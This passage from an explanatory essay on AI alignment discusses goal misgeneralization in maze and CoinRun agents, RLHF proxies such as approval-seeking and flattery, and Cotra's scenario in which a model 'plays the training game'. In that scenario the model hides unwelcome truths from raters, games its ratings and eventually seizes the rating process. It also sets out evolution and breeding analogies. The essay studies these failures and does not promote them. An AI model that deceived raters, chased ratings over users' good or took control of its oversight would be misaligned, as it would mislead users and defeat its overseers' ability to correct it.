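Results from other games in the same study were less encouraging. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it learned to go to the corner. When they placed the cheese at random within a small region around the corner during training, the agent still relied on location, even though going to the corner no longer matched the reward perfectly. This continued until the region was quite large. So a few informative examples may be enough in one task and too few in another.

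In another maze experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had favoured colour over shape, so the preference came from the network and the way it learned. When feedback doesn't distinguish between two goals, this kind of bias determines which one the system learns, even if nobody intended it.

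In one of the study's games, the agent earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests were plentiful in training and keys were scarce, so collecting keys was a good strategy. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent still collected all of them before opening the last chest, although it could use only half. Sometimes it even tried to pick up the keys displayed in a corner of the screen to show how many it had. Langosco and colleagues think that agents learn such proxies partly because they come up more often than the real goal. Approval likewise comes up more often in training than the café owner's good, because a rater can approve or disapprove of every answer, while the café takes months to succeed or fail and the result may never reach the training data.

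Two parts of one system can learn different proxies. The CoinRun agent had an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward lay ahead. The critic gave high estimates near the end wall whether or not it could see a coin there. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. If the actor had shared the critic's goal, it should have stopped at the wall, but it went straight through all 114 times it got there. The actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to value the wall, but neither had learned to value the coin. RLHF also passes a goal along in steps, from raters to a reward model and from the reward model to the assistant, so a proxy could replace the goal at either step.

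### Two per cent of the labels

The commenter who cited CoinRun in the dispute over counting arguments focused mainly on the 2%. Astronomically many strange rules would also have fitted those training levels, but they are presumably more complicated than fetching coins. The commenter compares this to estimating the bias of a coin that lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost every possible estimate is wrong, but the flips make values within a few points of 60% far more probable than the rest, so we can be confident the true figure is in that range.

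A critic replied that under any reasonable weighting for neural networks, the rules that perform well in training but don't do what people want still vastly outweigh the rules that do. The commenter answered that this argument would rule out things networks do learn, such as following instructions in other languages after instruction training in English. Belrose and Pope had faced a similar objection and given a similar answer, using addition as the example. The commenter added that none of this makes alignment easy.

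The commenter has the better case about what networks can learn from correct examples. But the critic acknowledged that people might get what they train for without getting what they want. That possibility matters much more once people supply the labels. In CoinRun, what people train for and what they want are the same, because the reward moves with the coin.

In the illustration with 1,000 comparisons, the two hypotheses also differed on 2% of cases, but those 20 labels were wrong. A network that can learn to fetch coins from 2% of its training levels may also be able to learn approval from 2% of its comparisons. The experiment is therefore encouraging only if developers can label the deciding cases correctly, since a few wrong labels may be enough to teach the wrong goal.

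If all 20 labels had been correct, the evidence would have favoured the user's good by the same factor of 4 × 10^25. If 11 had been correct and nine wrong, it would have favoured the user's good by a factor of 19², or 361, at least until the model found a rule that predicted the nine errors. Whether the rater is right 98% or 99% of the time overall makes almost no difference, because only those 20 labels out of 1,000 separate the two hypotheses.

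Developers would also have to know which 20 comparisons to correct. Moving a coin is easy because the designers can see that "right" and "coin" are different things. To find the comparisons where the raters' approval differs from what is good for the user, developers would have to find the raters' mistakes, and the raters don't know where those are. An accountant or a program could check the café's figures, which would produce better labels for questions about money but wouldn't help much with a letter to an estranged brother.

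### Training for the rating itself

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered what better labels would do to a very capable model. *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (Cotra, 2022) describes an imaginary company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex on a wide range of difficult tasks, largely with human feedback. Alex becomes good at making plans and learns a great deal about its own situation, including that it is being trained and that its raters have particular blind spots. Cotra compares Alex to a student who knows how the professor's politics affect the marks.

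She claims that such training favours "playing the training game", by which she means making one's behaviour look as good as possible to the people in charge, while knowingly going against their intentions whenever that earns more reward. She imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would earn more reward by concealing the discovery than by announcing it. In a more ordinary case, a model running a company's supply chain could improve the daily efficiency that its supervisors see and neglect protection against rare shortages that they don't think about.

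The 1,000 comparisons can also be used to distinguish aiming at the rating from a simple taste for flattery. Suppose a model gets one point each time it gives the answer the rater approves of. A model that always acts for the user's good scores 980. A habitual flatterer, which gives the warm answer in all 20 disputed cases, scores 1,000, and so does a model that aims at the rating itself. If the developers then correct 15 of the 20 labels, the well-meaning model rises to 995 and the flatterer falls to 985, but the model that aims at the rating changes its answers and still scores 1,000. Even if they correct all 20, the well-meaning model only ties with it.

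Cotra makes the same point more generally. Honesty and obedience can earn ratings as high as playing the training game, which means doing whatever gets the highest rating, only if the training data contain no situation where the model could see that dishonesty would earn a higher rating. More thoughtful raters, more varied tasks and penalties for bad behaviour would all make the model act better in ordinary use. But each also changes what the model has to do to get a high rating, and a model that pursues high ratings will adapt. Correcting mistakes can therefore remove a crude proxy but leave a more flexible one.

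One reply is that training might still favour honest models, because honesty is simpler or because the model learned it first. Cotra answers that gradient descent probably has many odd shortcomings, but it would be rash to rely on its having exactly the ones that suit us. Her answer is persuasive where dishonesty raises scores often and by a lot, but less so where the advantage is five points in 1,000, since the work on weak supervisors suggests that networks don't always learn every exception that would improve their scores. A model also has to try a deceptive answer before training can reward it. And if honest and rating-seeking models score the same, the scores don't favour either. Cotra suspects that the rating-seeker is still more likely, but she doesn't argue for it there.

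She also considers whether Alex might want to help people. She thinks this is more likely than a random goal such as making paperclips, because a drive to help would have earned rewards early on, before Alex understood how its training worked. But a drive to understand the world or to finish tasks quickly would have earned rewards too. Once Alex understood its situation, it could serve any of these aims by getting high ratings, so its ratings would no longer be evidence of which aims it had. If wanting to help ever led Alex to tell raters something unwelcome, it would lose points, and training would weaken the drive or teach Alex to hide it.

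Belrose and Pope's objection to counting applies to part of this, because a list of drives that would all have earned the same reward doesn't show that each is equally likely. A model that has learned from millions of examples of helpful answers may be much more likely to end up with a drive to help than with the others. But Cotra does establish that high ratings can't be the reason to expect a drive to help. The reason has to be the goal prior, or what the model learned before it understood that people were rating it.

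The danger in Cotra's story comes later, when copies of Alex do so much research so quickly that people can no longer follow it. Taking control of the rating process might then be the surest way to get high ratings. Cotra argues that a takeover is more likely than not if companies race ahead with only basic precautions and this kind of training is enough to produce such a model. She assumed racing and basic precautions as a starting point for discussion, not as predictions, and said she wasn't confident even of the conditional claim.

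Cotra also saw that ordinary safety tests would do little to settle the question. A model that stops misbehaving after its developers penalise a fault, and then passes new tests, may have learned either the intended lesson or what testers look for. She expected that both sides could go on citing the same good behaviour for years.

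## The case that there is no exact goal to locate

When Cotra asks whether a well-behaved model wants to help people or wants high ratings, she assumes that the model has one goal or the other before anyone tests it. Belrose and Pope doubt this. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, they call the view that a system's goal is basic and explains its behaviour goal realism. They prefer goal reductionism, on which talk of goals is a way of sorting patterns of behaviour. On this view, training gives a network many habits for particular situations, and people may find it convenient to sum up some of them as a goal. A self-aware model might describe itself this way too, but its behaviour would still have come before the description.

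Belrose put it more bluntly in an online discussion, calling goals "somewhat useful fictions for predicting a system's behavior in some domains". She and Pope accept that talk of goals will describe some AI systems well, but she objects when people take a description that works in some situations and rely on it in others.

This matters for the small-target argument, which assumes that training chooses between goals. If goals only summarise behaviour, the question becomes which behaviour training produces, and Belrose and Pope can point to networks that learn to add. Belrose describes this as a fallback argument for readers who still want to count goals after hearing the case against counting.

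Goal realism would be easier to defend if networks kept their goals separate from their planning ability, so that replacing the goal would redirect the same abilities. Carlsmith calls this clean goal-directedness, as opposed to the messy kind, in which the two are intertwined. Belrose and Pope expect the messy kind. They quote Millidge's argument that full separation is inefficient, because a system that could pursue any goal has to keep information that is useless for its present one and can't take shortcuts that work for only one task.

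### What the frog is snapping at

Belrose and Pope take one of their illustrations from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who drew the opposite lesson from it. In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor asks what a frog is after when it snaps at a fly. Small black dots in the frog's habitat are quite often flies, so a frog that aims at black dots catches exactly as many flies as one that aims at flies. Both are equally likely to survive and breed, so nothing in the frog's evolutionary history settles whether it aims at flies or at black dots.

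Fodor considers two ways to explain how natural selection could select for one trait rather than another that always accompanies it. The first compares natural selection to a breeder, but a breeder can select for one thing rather than another because she has something in mind, and natural selection doesn't. His example is a grandmother who picks zinnias that will sell well at market. Even if the best sellers always have elaborate roots, she is selecting for price, not roots.

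The other solution is to find laws about which traits succeed. With such laws, we could predict how each frog would do in a world where most of the dots were pellets. Fodor thinks there are probably no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends on the creature and its surroundings; for example, being green is good camouflage only against a green background.

He concluded that natural selection can't explain why creatures have the traits they do, because that would require saying what each trait was selected for. Biologists can still give a plausible history of how a trait spread. Historians do the same when they say Napoleon lost at Waterloo because the ground was too muddy for a cavalry charge, although no law connects mud with the outcomes of battles.

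Fodor assumed that the frog's aim has an exact content, and when he saw that natural selection couldn't supply one, he rejected the theory. The philosopher Alex Rosenberg replied in 2013 that Fodor should have rejected the exact content instead. On his account, selection only removes what fails, so it never has to separate flies from dots while the two occur together. He thinks human thoughts are also less exact than the sentences we use to report them. Belrose and Pope apply this to AI. They argue that training has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, but doesn't have to give them a perfectly precise aim.

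*Darwin and Disjunction* replies to Fodor differently, arguing that a mental state counts as solving a problem of survival only under particular descriptions. The frog solves such a problem by catching food, not by catching dots as such. Foraging theory, the study of how animals find food, needs descriptions of this kind to make its generalisations. This gives biologists a good reason to describe the frog's target as "prey", but they can't use it to predict what the frog would do with a pellet.

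AI developers, like the grandmother and unlike evolution, have something in mind, so there is a fact about what they are selecting for. But her intention has no effect on the flowers. If the zinnias that sell best have elaborate roots, she will end up with elaborate roots whether she cares about them or not. Likewise, developers who want good advice but reward answers that raters like will get whatever produces answers that raters like.

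### The hospital that never operates

Some networks may contain an explicit target and search for ways to reach it. Belrose and Pope argue that even then the target needn't be the goal of the whole system. They imagine hospital software that generates N plans for an operation with a language model, uses a classifier to estimate how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimated risk.

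The natural description of this system, that it wants to avoid lawsuits, is incomplete because its behaviour also depends on which plans the language model tends to suggest. Suppose one suggestion in a billion involves blackmail, and the software compares 1,000 plans for each operation. A blackmail plan would then turn up about once in a million operations, and the software would choose it only if it scored better than the 999 others.

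Raising N makes the search more powerful, but Belrose and Pope don't expect it to make the plans cunning. The classifier learned from past hospital plans, so the highest-scoring plans would be full of features that correlated with safety in those records. Their example is a plan in which staff clean the operating room constantly and never perform the operation. A plan that included blackmailing the managers wouldn't score as well, because replacing the blackmail with more cleaning would raise its score.

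The example weakens the step from "this system contains a score" to "this system will pursue that score by any means", but it offers much less reassurance about proxies. A spotless room doesn't help a patient who needs her appendix out, and a more thorough search makes it more likely that she will get the room without the operation. We can tell that such plans no longer serve the hospital's purpose without deciding what goal the software has.

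The example also depends on a classifier that learned only from old plans. If developers kept retraining it on whether the software's own plans led to lawsuits, plans that frightened patients out of suing could start to score well.

### Many motives with different triggers

Pope and Alex Turner had earlier proposed a related view of people, in 2022. Their shard theory holds that human values are a collection of influences on decisions, called shards, that become active in particular contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, uses friendship as an example. When a friend smiles, the brain's reward centre responds, and the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke, grow stronger. In time they form a lasting influence on decisions about friends.

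*Shard Theory* retells Pope and Turner's example of a baby who enjoys juice. The baby learns that grabbing at the pouch, moving around to find it and working out where it might be all help it get a drink. AI developers often use reinforcement learning too, so similar collections of motives might form in their systems. Udell and Noosphere89 define a shard, in both brains and artificial networks, as a computation that steers behaviour in certain contexts. Reinforcement makes a shard more likely to activate again when the network receives similar inputs.

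On this view, a single model could have all four motives in the café example. A page of figures might bring out a habit of checking sums, and the user's excitement might bring out a habit of cheering her on.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) gives the idea some support. It examines a small network, one of Langosco and colleagues' cheese-finding agents. When the researchers moved the cheese out of its usual corner, the agent went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. They concluded that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context. Asking whether its real goal was the cheese or the corner would therefore be a mistake, because the question assumes it had only one.

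But the researchers also found that the network represents these goals internally and redundantly, across many of its parts. There were facts inside the agent to discover, though they were less tidy than a single goal. Shard theory is less radical than goal reductionism in this respect, because shards are parts of a network that cause its behaviour, and an observer could be wrong about them.

### When the dots are pellets

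Suppose two frogs eat equally well in a pond, though one snaps at any small black dot and the other only at dots that smell like flies. If someone moves them to a pond where most of the small black dots are pellets, the first frog will fill its stomach with pellets. Rosenberg could decline to say whether it has mistaken pellets for flies or has succeeded in catching dots. He may be right that there is no answer, but whoever looks after the frogs still needs to know which one will starve.

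Two models can differ in the same way. They might give identical answers throughout training, but afterwards one might tell the café owner that her savings will run out in eight months while the other praises her menu. Belrose and Pope can hardly dismiss this difference, since they hold that an agent's goal can't change unless its behaviour changes in some possible situation. They expect a model to pursue goals similar to the ones its training data illustrate. But the data include examples of flattery as well as honest advice, and Belrose and Pope consider it an open question which patterns will have more influence in unfamiliar situations.

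So they disagree with the pessimists less than the argument about goals suggests. Belrose says that developers can clearly steer a model's behaviour in training, and that the only question is whether this carries over to new situations. She thinks the evidence from language models strongly suggests that it does. MIRI expects it to fail in much more capable systems. Either could be right whether or not models have exact inner goals, just as the CoinRun agent would have missed the coin whatever goal people ascribed to it.

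A mixture of motives can also cause trouble when the users change but the model doesn't. A model might give frank advice to 90% of calm users and 30% of excited ones. If one user in ten is excited, it is frank 84% of the time. If a company then builds it into an app for people starting a business, and half of them are excited, that figure falls to 60%.

### Whether long tasks produce steadier goals

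Goal reductionism seems most natural for a system that answers one question at a time. A model that works alone for hours has to keep returning to the same end after things go wrong. Take a task of 200 steps, with a 1% chance at each step of a mistake that ruins the result. A system that can't recover from mistakes finishes with a probability of

0.99^200 ≈ 13%

If it repairs nine mistakes out of ten, the risk at each step falls to 0.1%, and the probability of finishing becomes

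0.999^200 ≈ 82%

Training on such tasks therefore favours whatever brings a system back on course after many different setbacks. This is much of what people mean by pursuing a goal. A description of the system's goal would predict much more of its behaviour than a list of its habits would.

Variety may have a similar effect. An assistant has to plan a wedding for one user and repair a database for the next, so the separation that Millidge thought demanding may be worthwhile when the range of tasks is wide enough. But that applies to the goal in the user's request. The model's standard for a finished job could still depend on a tangle of habits. A model that has learned to write software might return after every setback to getting the tests to pass, whether or not the program does what the user needs.

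In *What I mean by alignment is in large part about making...*, Soares predicts that by the time an AI is fully superintelligent, it will have resolved many of its inconsistencies and will act as if it had one particular goal. A commenter doubts this, because humans are the only general intelligence we know of and they seem to remain uncertain about their goals.

The maze agent can't settle the question because it is a small network and its tasks are short. Human experience gives the commenter some support, since people finish doctorates and build cathedrals without coming to pursue only one goal. But the comparison is limited, because nobody has trained a person on a million long projects and scored each one at the end.

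### Testing where the value and the proxy diverge

Developers can study what a model does when the intended value and a proxy call for different actions without settling whether the model has an exact goal. In a maze, researchers can control how often this happens. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a way of editing mazes that puts the cheese in a random place with probability α and in its usual corner the rest of the time. A higher α produces more mazes in which going to the corner misses the cheese. The best strategy is to take a shortest path to the cheese, so researchers can calculate the maximum possible reward in a given maze and compare it with the reward an agent actually earns.

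Carlsmith proposes a behavioural standard for safety. In his view, the motives that matter most are those that make a model reject harmful actions. Together they must produce safe behaviour on whatever dangerous inputs the model meets, but they needn't resemble human motives or involve caring about the same long-term outcomes as people do. Meeting this standard is easier than giving a model one exact goal, though developers still have to foresee those inputs or rely on good behaviour extending to the ones they missed.

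Testers can compare a route with the shortest path, but they have no such standard for an assistant's replies. They would first need to know which reply is good for each user, as would developers who want to correct raters' labels.

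## What human evolution shows about narrowly missing a target

Yudkowsky and Soares support their story about the barn-painting AI with a real case, human evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, natural selection favoured brains that helped spread their owners' genes. Yet hardly anyone today tries to spread their genes as widely as possible. They argue that if selection could produce minds that care about other things, training an AI could too.

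### From spreading genes to liking sweets

Biologists measure success at spreading genes as inclusive genetic fitness, which counts the copies an organism passes on through its own offspring and through relatives it helps. A child carries half of each parent's genes, and a niece carries a quarter of her aunt's. So a woman who raises two children, and whose help allows her sister to raise two more, does as well by this measure as a woman who raises three children and helps nobody.

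Natural selection favored genes for brains that wanted food, sex, status and children, because people who got these things usually left more descendants. It made no difference to selection whether someone ate fruit to stay fertile or because it was sweet. Much later, people began to change their surroundings faster than they could evolve. Contraception now makes it easy to have sex without conceiving, and artificial sweeteners taste sweet but supply almost no calories. People use both because they still want what their ancestors wanted, even though getting it no longer spreads their genes as it once did.

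Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page of the supplement to their book, why selection produced these wants instead of a wish to spread one's genes. A squirrel hoards nuts because it has an urge to. It might hoard better if it were following a plan to survive the winter and mate in spring, since the few available studies suggest that squirrels fail to recover at least 70% of what they hide. But such a plan requires concepts of winter, eating and mating, and squirrels' ancestors had to get through the winter before any of them had a brain capable of those concepts.

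Taste has a similar history. They write that our ancestors "had to eat before they were smart". Linking the taste of sugar to an existing system of pleasure was a much easier genetic change than building in a concept of nutrition and linking that to pleasure.

They expect gradient descent to work in much the same way, strengthening whatever most easily improves a model's behaviour at each step. They think models that flatter users have acquired something like the squirrel's urge, a drive to praise people whether or not the praise helps them.

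Most people love their children, which is very close to what natural selection favoured, but it isn't the same as caring about fitness. Parents would presumably go on loving their children if the children somehow stopped having genomes. In a thought experiment by Soares, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a calculating device that is better at leading you to safe places with plenty of food. If you worry that the change would put off potential mates, the person will also make you more attractive. A being that cared only about fitness would accept, but most people would refuse. Few people would agree to die so that their atoms could go into a replacement devoted to spreading their genes, either.

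Soares separates this point about people from his more controversial claim that the future would not be good if an AI cared about goodness as only one motive among many. The point about people is hard to dispute. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who pioneered evolutionary psychology in the late 1980s, already rejected the idea that people and animals decide what to do by trying to maximise fitness.

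### What a birth rate can show

Falling birth rates are the usual statistical support for the argument. In 2024 the European Union's total fertility rate was 1.34 live births per woman, the lowest since the official series began in 2001, according to The Brussels Times' *EU fertility falls to historic low, exposing decades-long population challenge*. The replacement rate, at which each generation is as large as the last, is about 2.10. If the EU's rate stayed at 1.34 and nobody moved in or out, each generation would be about 64% as large as the one before, and the third generation after today's parents would be about 26% as large as theirs.

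Europeans have better food and medicine than almost any of their ancestors. Most could raise more children than they do, so their fertility rate is good evidence that they aren't trying to have as many as possible, but much weaker evidence about what they want instead. The rate combines one year's births to women of every age, so it falls when women put off having children, even if they have just as many in the end. A couple who wanted three children but could afford space for only one also affects the rate in the same way as a couple who wanted only one.

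The fertility rate also doesn't measure fitness, which depends on how a person's genes fare compared with other people's. Someone who raises two children when the average is 1.34 has above-average fitness.

### Breeding pale moths

Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI risk, disputes the starting point. In his view, fitness is a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait, not the target of selection. He imagines breeding moths because he likes pale ones. At first, the pale variant makes up 60% of the copies of the colour gene. He lets all the pale moths breed, along with three-quarters of the in-between ones and half of the dark ones. If each breeding moth contributes the same number of eggs or sperm, the pale variant makes up 67.5% of the copies in the next generation.

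Sotala was breeding for paleness, but we can still calculate each variant's fitness in this process. Each copy of the pale variant leaves 45 copies on average, and each copy of the dark variant leaves 32.5. These figures measure how strongly he favoured paleness, and it would be odd to say that he was breeding for fitness.

The arithmetic is the same if birds do the selecting by eating the moths they can see. The colour that survives best can also change. Peppered moths in England were mostly pale until factories blackened the cities. Dark moths then became more common, but pale ones took over again once the pollution cleared. Sotala thinks that human evolution likewise favoured many traits at different times, including the desires to have sex, to have children and to look after them, all of which people still have.

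He also doubts that contraception marked a sharp break. Long before modern contraceptives, foragers kept their families small, often by killing or neglecting newborns they could not support. Farmers could put children to work and tended to have more of them. Modern city life may resemble foraging in this respect. If so, our evolved motives have always produced small families in such conditions.

A critic replied that each colour spread when it helped moths survive and reproduce, rather than at random, so survival and reproduction explain the whole sequence of colours better than any one colour does. He added that the argument from evolution works even if people have acquired no new desires, because their old desires now have different consequences.

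Sotala answered him by separating two versions of the argument. He accepts the weaker one, that a motive's effects don't depend on what the process that created it was selecting for, so behaviour may drift some unknown distance when conditions change. But he rejects the stronger claim that human history gives us good reason to expect the drift to be enormous. I think he is right, since people who use contraception still mostly want children, and go to great lengths for the ones they have.

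Sotala suggests that training an AI to care about human values is more like selecting people to care about their offspring than like selecting them for fitness. That would be encouraging, because parental care has lasted. But parental care is evidence only that a motive can last, not that it will be the one the developers intended. When raters score a model's answers, training selects for answers that raters like. By Sotala's reasoning, whatever motive produces those answers should be hard to dislodge, and it could be a wish for approval.

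### Eight billion people

Jacob Cannell thinks evolution is an example of successful alignment. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, he sets the score of a typical great ape species at 1 and humanity's at more than 10,000. Since there are about eight billion people, that implies fewer than 800,000 apes in a typical species. The "sharp left turn" in his title is Soares's name for a point at which an AI's abilities leap ahead of its good behaviour. Our ancestors' abilities made such a leap, and by Cannell's measure humanity gained enormously.

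He adds that if intelligence often turned species away from reproduction, we might expect to find ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or elephants that later stopped breeding. As far as he knows, nobody has found any.

Cannell dismisses contraception as a detail. He argues that people have many overlapping drives, and that it doesn't matter if these fail in most individuals, provided the species multiplies. Some people seem to aim at something close to fitness, and he mentions the old nobility, with its talk of bloodlines, as an example. If the other drives failed too often, the genes of such people would become more common.

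His critics replied that he was using the wrong measure of success. Selection favours genes that become more common relative to the alternatives, whatever happens to the size of the population. Their example was a gene that helps its carriers reproduce but makes everyone in the species reproduce slightly less. Suppose that couples raise 2.0 children on average before the gene appears. Carrying it adds 0.2, but once everyone carries it, the harm it does takes away 0.5. Carriers always have 0.2 more children than non-carriers, so the gene spreads until every couple carries it and raises 1.7 children. The population then shrinks by 15% a generation. A gene with the opposite effects would die out, even though it would have made the species more numerous.

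By this standard, people who choose to have fewer children than they could are failing at what selection favours, however many people there are. Cannell answered that relative frequency gives odd results too, since a gene that cut a population from a million to ten would score perfectly if all ten carried it. He also argued that groups and species compete, as genes do, and that humanity is not a failure by any reasonable measure. The last point seems fair as a description of the past.

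But the success may not last. The economists Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick estimate that global fertility is probably below replacement as of 2026, according to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*. The UN's central projection puts the drop below replacement about two decades away. One commenter on Cannell's essay expects selection to correct any shortfall, because groups that have more children will make up more of each later generation. Another thinks culture changes too fast for genes to keep up. Neither outcome would settle whether people share selection's target. A recovery might only mean that people who wanted large families had replaced people who didn't.

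A species also differs from a single AI in that it contains millions of individuals with different desires, and selection continues to act on all of them. Someone asked Cannell to imagine a single superintelligent AI that cared about human welfare only as much as a randomly chosen person cares about having as many descendants as possible. He agreed that this would not be a success. He expects there to be many AIs instead, each at least slightly inclined to favour people, with other aims that differ and so cancel out. But the AIs' errors will cancel only if they are independent. If many models learn to seek approval from similar raters, their errors will be similar and won't cancel.

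### Learning within a lifetime

Pope objects that selection never trained anyone's values directly. Genes build the brain's learning rules and its reward circuits, such as the ones that make sugar pleasant, and each brain then learns from its own experience what to want. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, he calculates that a brain making two updates a second would make about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. In the same time, selection slightly changes the balance of genes in the population. When the generation dies, everything its members learned is lost, except what they passed on through culture.

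The agent in CoinRun learned to run right in one set of levels, and then ran past the coin in another. A child who grows up in a city, by contrast, learns her tastes from the rewards she gets there. Pope therefore calls ancestral and modern humans different training runs, rather than a single system that evolution trained in one environment and that now lives in another. They may well behave differently, but that doesn't show that a system will abandon its trained behaviour when its surroundings change.

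Pope compares evolution to a carmaker run by clowns who use landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but other carmakers have nothing to learn from its safety record. He says that to repeat evolution's mistake, an AI developer would have to build a learner whose rewards had no connection with human values, give it billions of times more learning than the process that designed it, and then leave it unsupervised.

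He thinks it is more useful to compare the rewards a person gets in life with the values that person ends up with, partly because humans evolved only once, whereas billions of people have each learned their own values. In one discussion, he gave this comparison about 66% of the weight in predicting what AI systems will value and evolution about 4%, with the rest going to other evidence, such as results in machine learning. He said he had not thought about the numbers very deeply.

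Humans provide some encouraging evidence. Someone who has grown up loving dogs probably doesn't want a future without them, and Pope sees no reason to think more power would change her mind. People born blind lack visual rewards but still end up with human values, so acquiring them can't depend on getting every detail of the reward system right.

But people don't simply learn to want reward. If you offered them a button that stimulated their reward circuits as strongly as possible but killed everyone else, most would refuse to press it. Pope accepts this, and claims only that what a person comes to value is predictably related to what their rewards reinforce. A model trained on café plans might then come to value whatever tended to go with high marks, such as correct sums or delighted users. The comparison with human learning suggests that a bizarre goal is less likely, but gives little reason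 to think the model will value correct sums more than delighted users.

Another difference is that evolution has already determined which experiences feel good to a child, whereas AI developers have to design the rewards for their systems. One critic said that this part of the developers' work looks much more like evolution than like learning within a lifetime. Pope replied that developers could fit a reward model to human judgements, or train on those judgements directly. This answer is reasonable if the judgements are good.

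Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, did not find Pope's argument reassuring. He replied that if people's values depend on the details of what they learn from, AI systems' values will too, and developers will keep training more capable systems on new data with new methods. Pope answered that a model's values can only come from its training. That makes it possible to influence them, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will do it well.

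Mowshowitz also asked what we would have concluded if people had turned out to care mainly about their genetic fitness. That would surely have been good news for anyone hoping to align AI systems, so the fact that people don't must make us at least slightly less hopeful. Pope said he could not say what he would conclude, because a world like that would overturn nearly everything he believes about how such processes work. Mowshowitz's logic is right, but it doesn't establish how much less hopeful we should be.

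### Dogs and their breeders

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that natural selection is a relatively weak analogy for AI training because developers can deliberately shape training. He prefers to compare it with animal breeding. If people were bred for friendliness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), he thinks they would quite likely have both traits across the range of behaviour we see in people now. If the smartest of the friendly people kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thinks it might not break down until far beyond current human abilities. He calls this conclusion tentative, and in the same essay he agrees with Yudkowsky that powerful AI systems have a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity.

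*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* develops the idea using the example of dogs. Over ten thousand years alongside people, dogs have acquired strong hormonal responses to human faces, and they now have smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of stress hormones than wolves. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked.

The essay argues that AI developers have advantages over dog breeders. A breeder must wait for useful variations to appear, whereas gradient descent can adjust every weight in response to every example. Developers can also choose what to reward, while human brains sometimes reward cruelty and cheating. But the essay considers dogs only a partial success, because a superintelligent dog might decide to replace us with more devoted owners.

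Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) similarly argues that selection need not make AI systems selfish or dangerous, because the result depends on the selection pressures and on who controls them. But someone can control the selection without fully controlling the result. Fodor's grandmother, for example, chose which zinnias to grow but could still have ended up with elaborate roots she didn't intend.

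A member of MIRI's staff, speaking for himself, made the same point about tigers. The animals they hunt are bad at telling orange from green, so the need to hide from prey did nothing to prevent bright orange fur. He also mentioned pugs and bulldogs, whose breeders got the look they wanted but also caused breathing problems. He expects AI training to have many more unwelcome side effects, because models can vary in far more ways than dogs. A critic answered that developers can also specify billions of examples of the behaviour they want, which no dog breeder can do. The critic thinks the danger is that developers will choose the wrong examples.

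Breeding depends as much on what the breeder can observe as on what she wants. If she spends ten minutes with each puppy and breeds from the friendliest, she is selecting for whatever makes a good impression in ten minutes. Most of those puppies may really be friendly, but some may only be good with strangers. She could find out by living with them for a year, but a rater who reads the café owner's answer and moves on has no such opportunity.

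The essay on selective breeding acknowledges a problem of this kind. It says that when users are in psychological distress, the most common failure is that models endorse their delusions, and it blames the goal of making models enjoyable to use. If that is right, developers got the trait they selected for. Breeding is therefore a good reason to expect training to produce the traits it rewards, but also a reason to worry about rewarding approval.

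### A target without a concept

Yudkowsky and Soares's account of the squirrel contains two possible reasons why selection missed its target. One is that a simple urge to hoard got squirrels through the winter without their knowing why it helped. Selection could produce that urge far more easily than an ability to plan ahead, even though squirrels that planned might have done better. The other is that squirrels had no concept of reproductive success for a motive to attach to, and if rewards strengthen whatever is already in a mind, they couldn't have strengthened that concept.

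Language models don't have the problem of the missing concept, because they learn about human values in pretraining, before a rater scores any of their answers. The essay on selective breeding points out that genomes contain no concept of fitness, whereas a current model can define it very well. It adds that careful post-training can, to a large extent, connect such concepts to a model's motives.

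Evolution has never had a fair chance to make that connection, because biologists worked out the idea of inclusive fitness only in the 1960s and most people have never heard of it. Even if some genes made people more inclined to care about it, selection has had only two or three generations to spread them. We therefore can't learn from human history what happens when a mind has a clear concept of the target throughout its training.

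Parental love is the closest we have to such a case. Our ancestors could recognise their own children, selection favoured caring about them, and the motive has survived farming, cities and contraception. This supports the optimists' view that training can attach a lasting motive to a concept the learner already has. But the motive attached to children rather than to genes, which makes it a stable near miss in terms of fitness. Parents can love an adopted child just as much, although raising one usually does nothing to spread their own genes.

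The other reason for missing the target still applies to AI, because a drive that the developers didn't intend can also earn high marks and can be easier for training to find. In evolution, a concept that brains already had, such as sweetness, competed with one they lacked. In a language model, the concepts of good advice and approval are both available. The 1,000 comparisons showed how feedback could favour approval even then, and that calculation didn't use facts about evolution.

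The odds form of Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much evidence remains. The hypothesis is that training usually produces proxies even in a learner that already has a concept of the target. Suppose that if it is true, there is a 99% chance that evolution would produce people who don't aim at fitness. If it is false, the chance may still be 90%, because our ancestors had no concept of fitness. Observing that people don't aim at fitness then multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by only 0.99 / 0.90, or about 1.1, which would move someone from 50% to about 52%. Someone who thought the missing concept mattered much less might use 33% instead of 90%. The odds would then triple, and 50% would become 75%.

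Yudkowsky and Soares's own explanation favours updating less on human evolution. They say that squirrels and people ended up with crude urges largely because their ancestors could not understand anything better. The more of the mismatch this explains, the less we can learn from it about models that do understand. Evolution still shows that selecting for one thing can produce a capable mind that wants another, and that pursuing the second can keep achieving the first for a very long time before it stops doing so. But Langosco and colleagues showed the first of these points in agents whose rewards and surroundings they controlled, which makes their experiments easier to learn from than a species that evolved once.

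## Whether human raters reward agreement over truth

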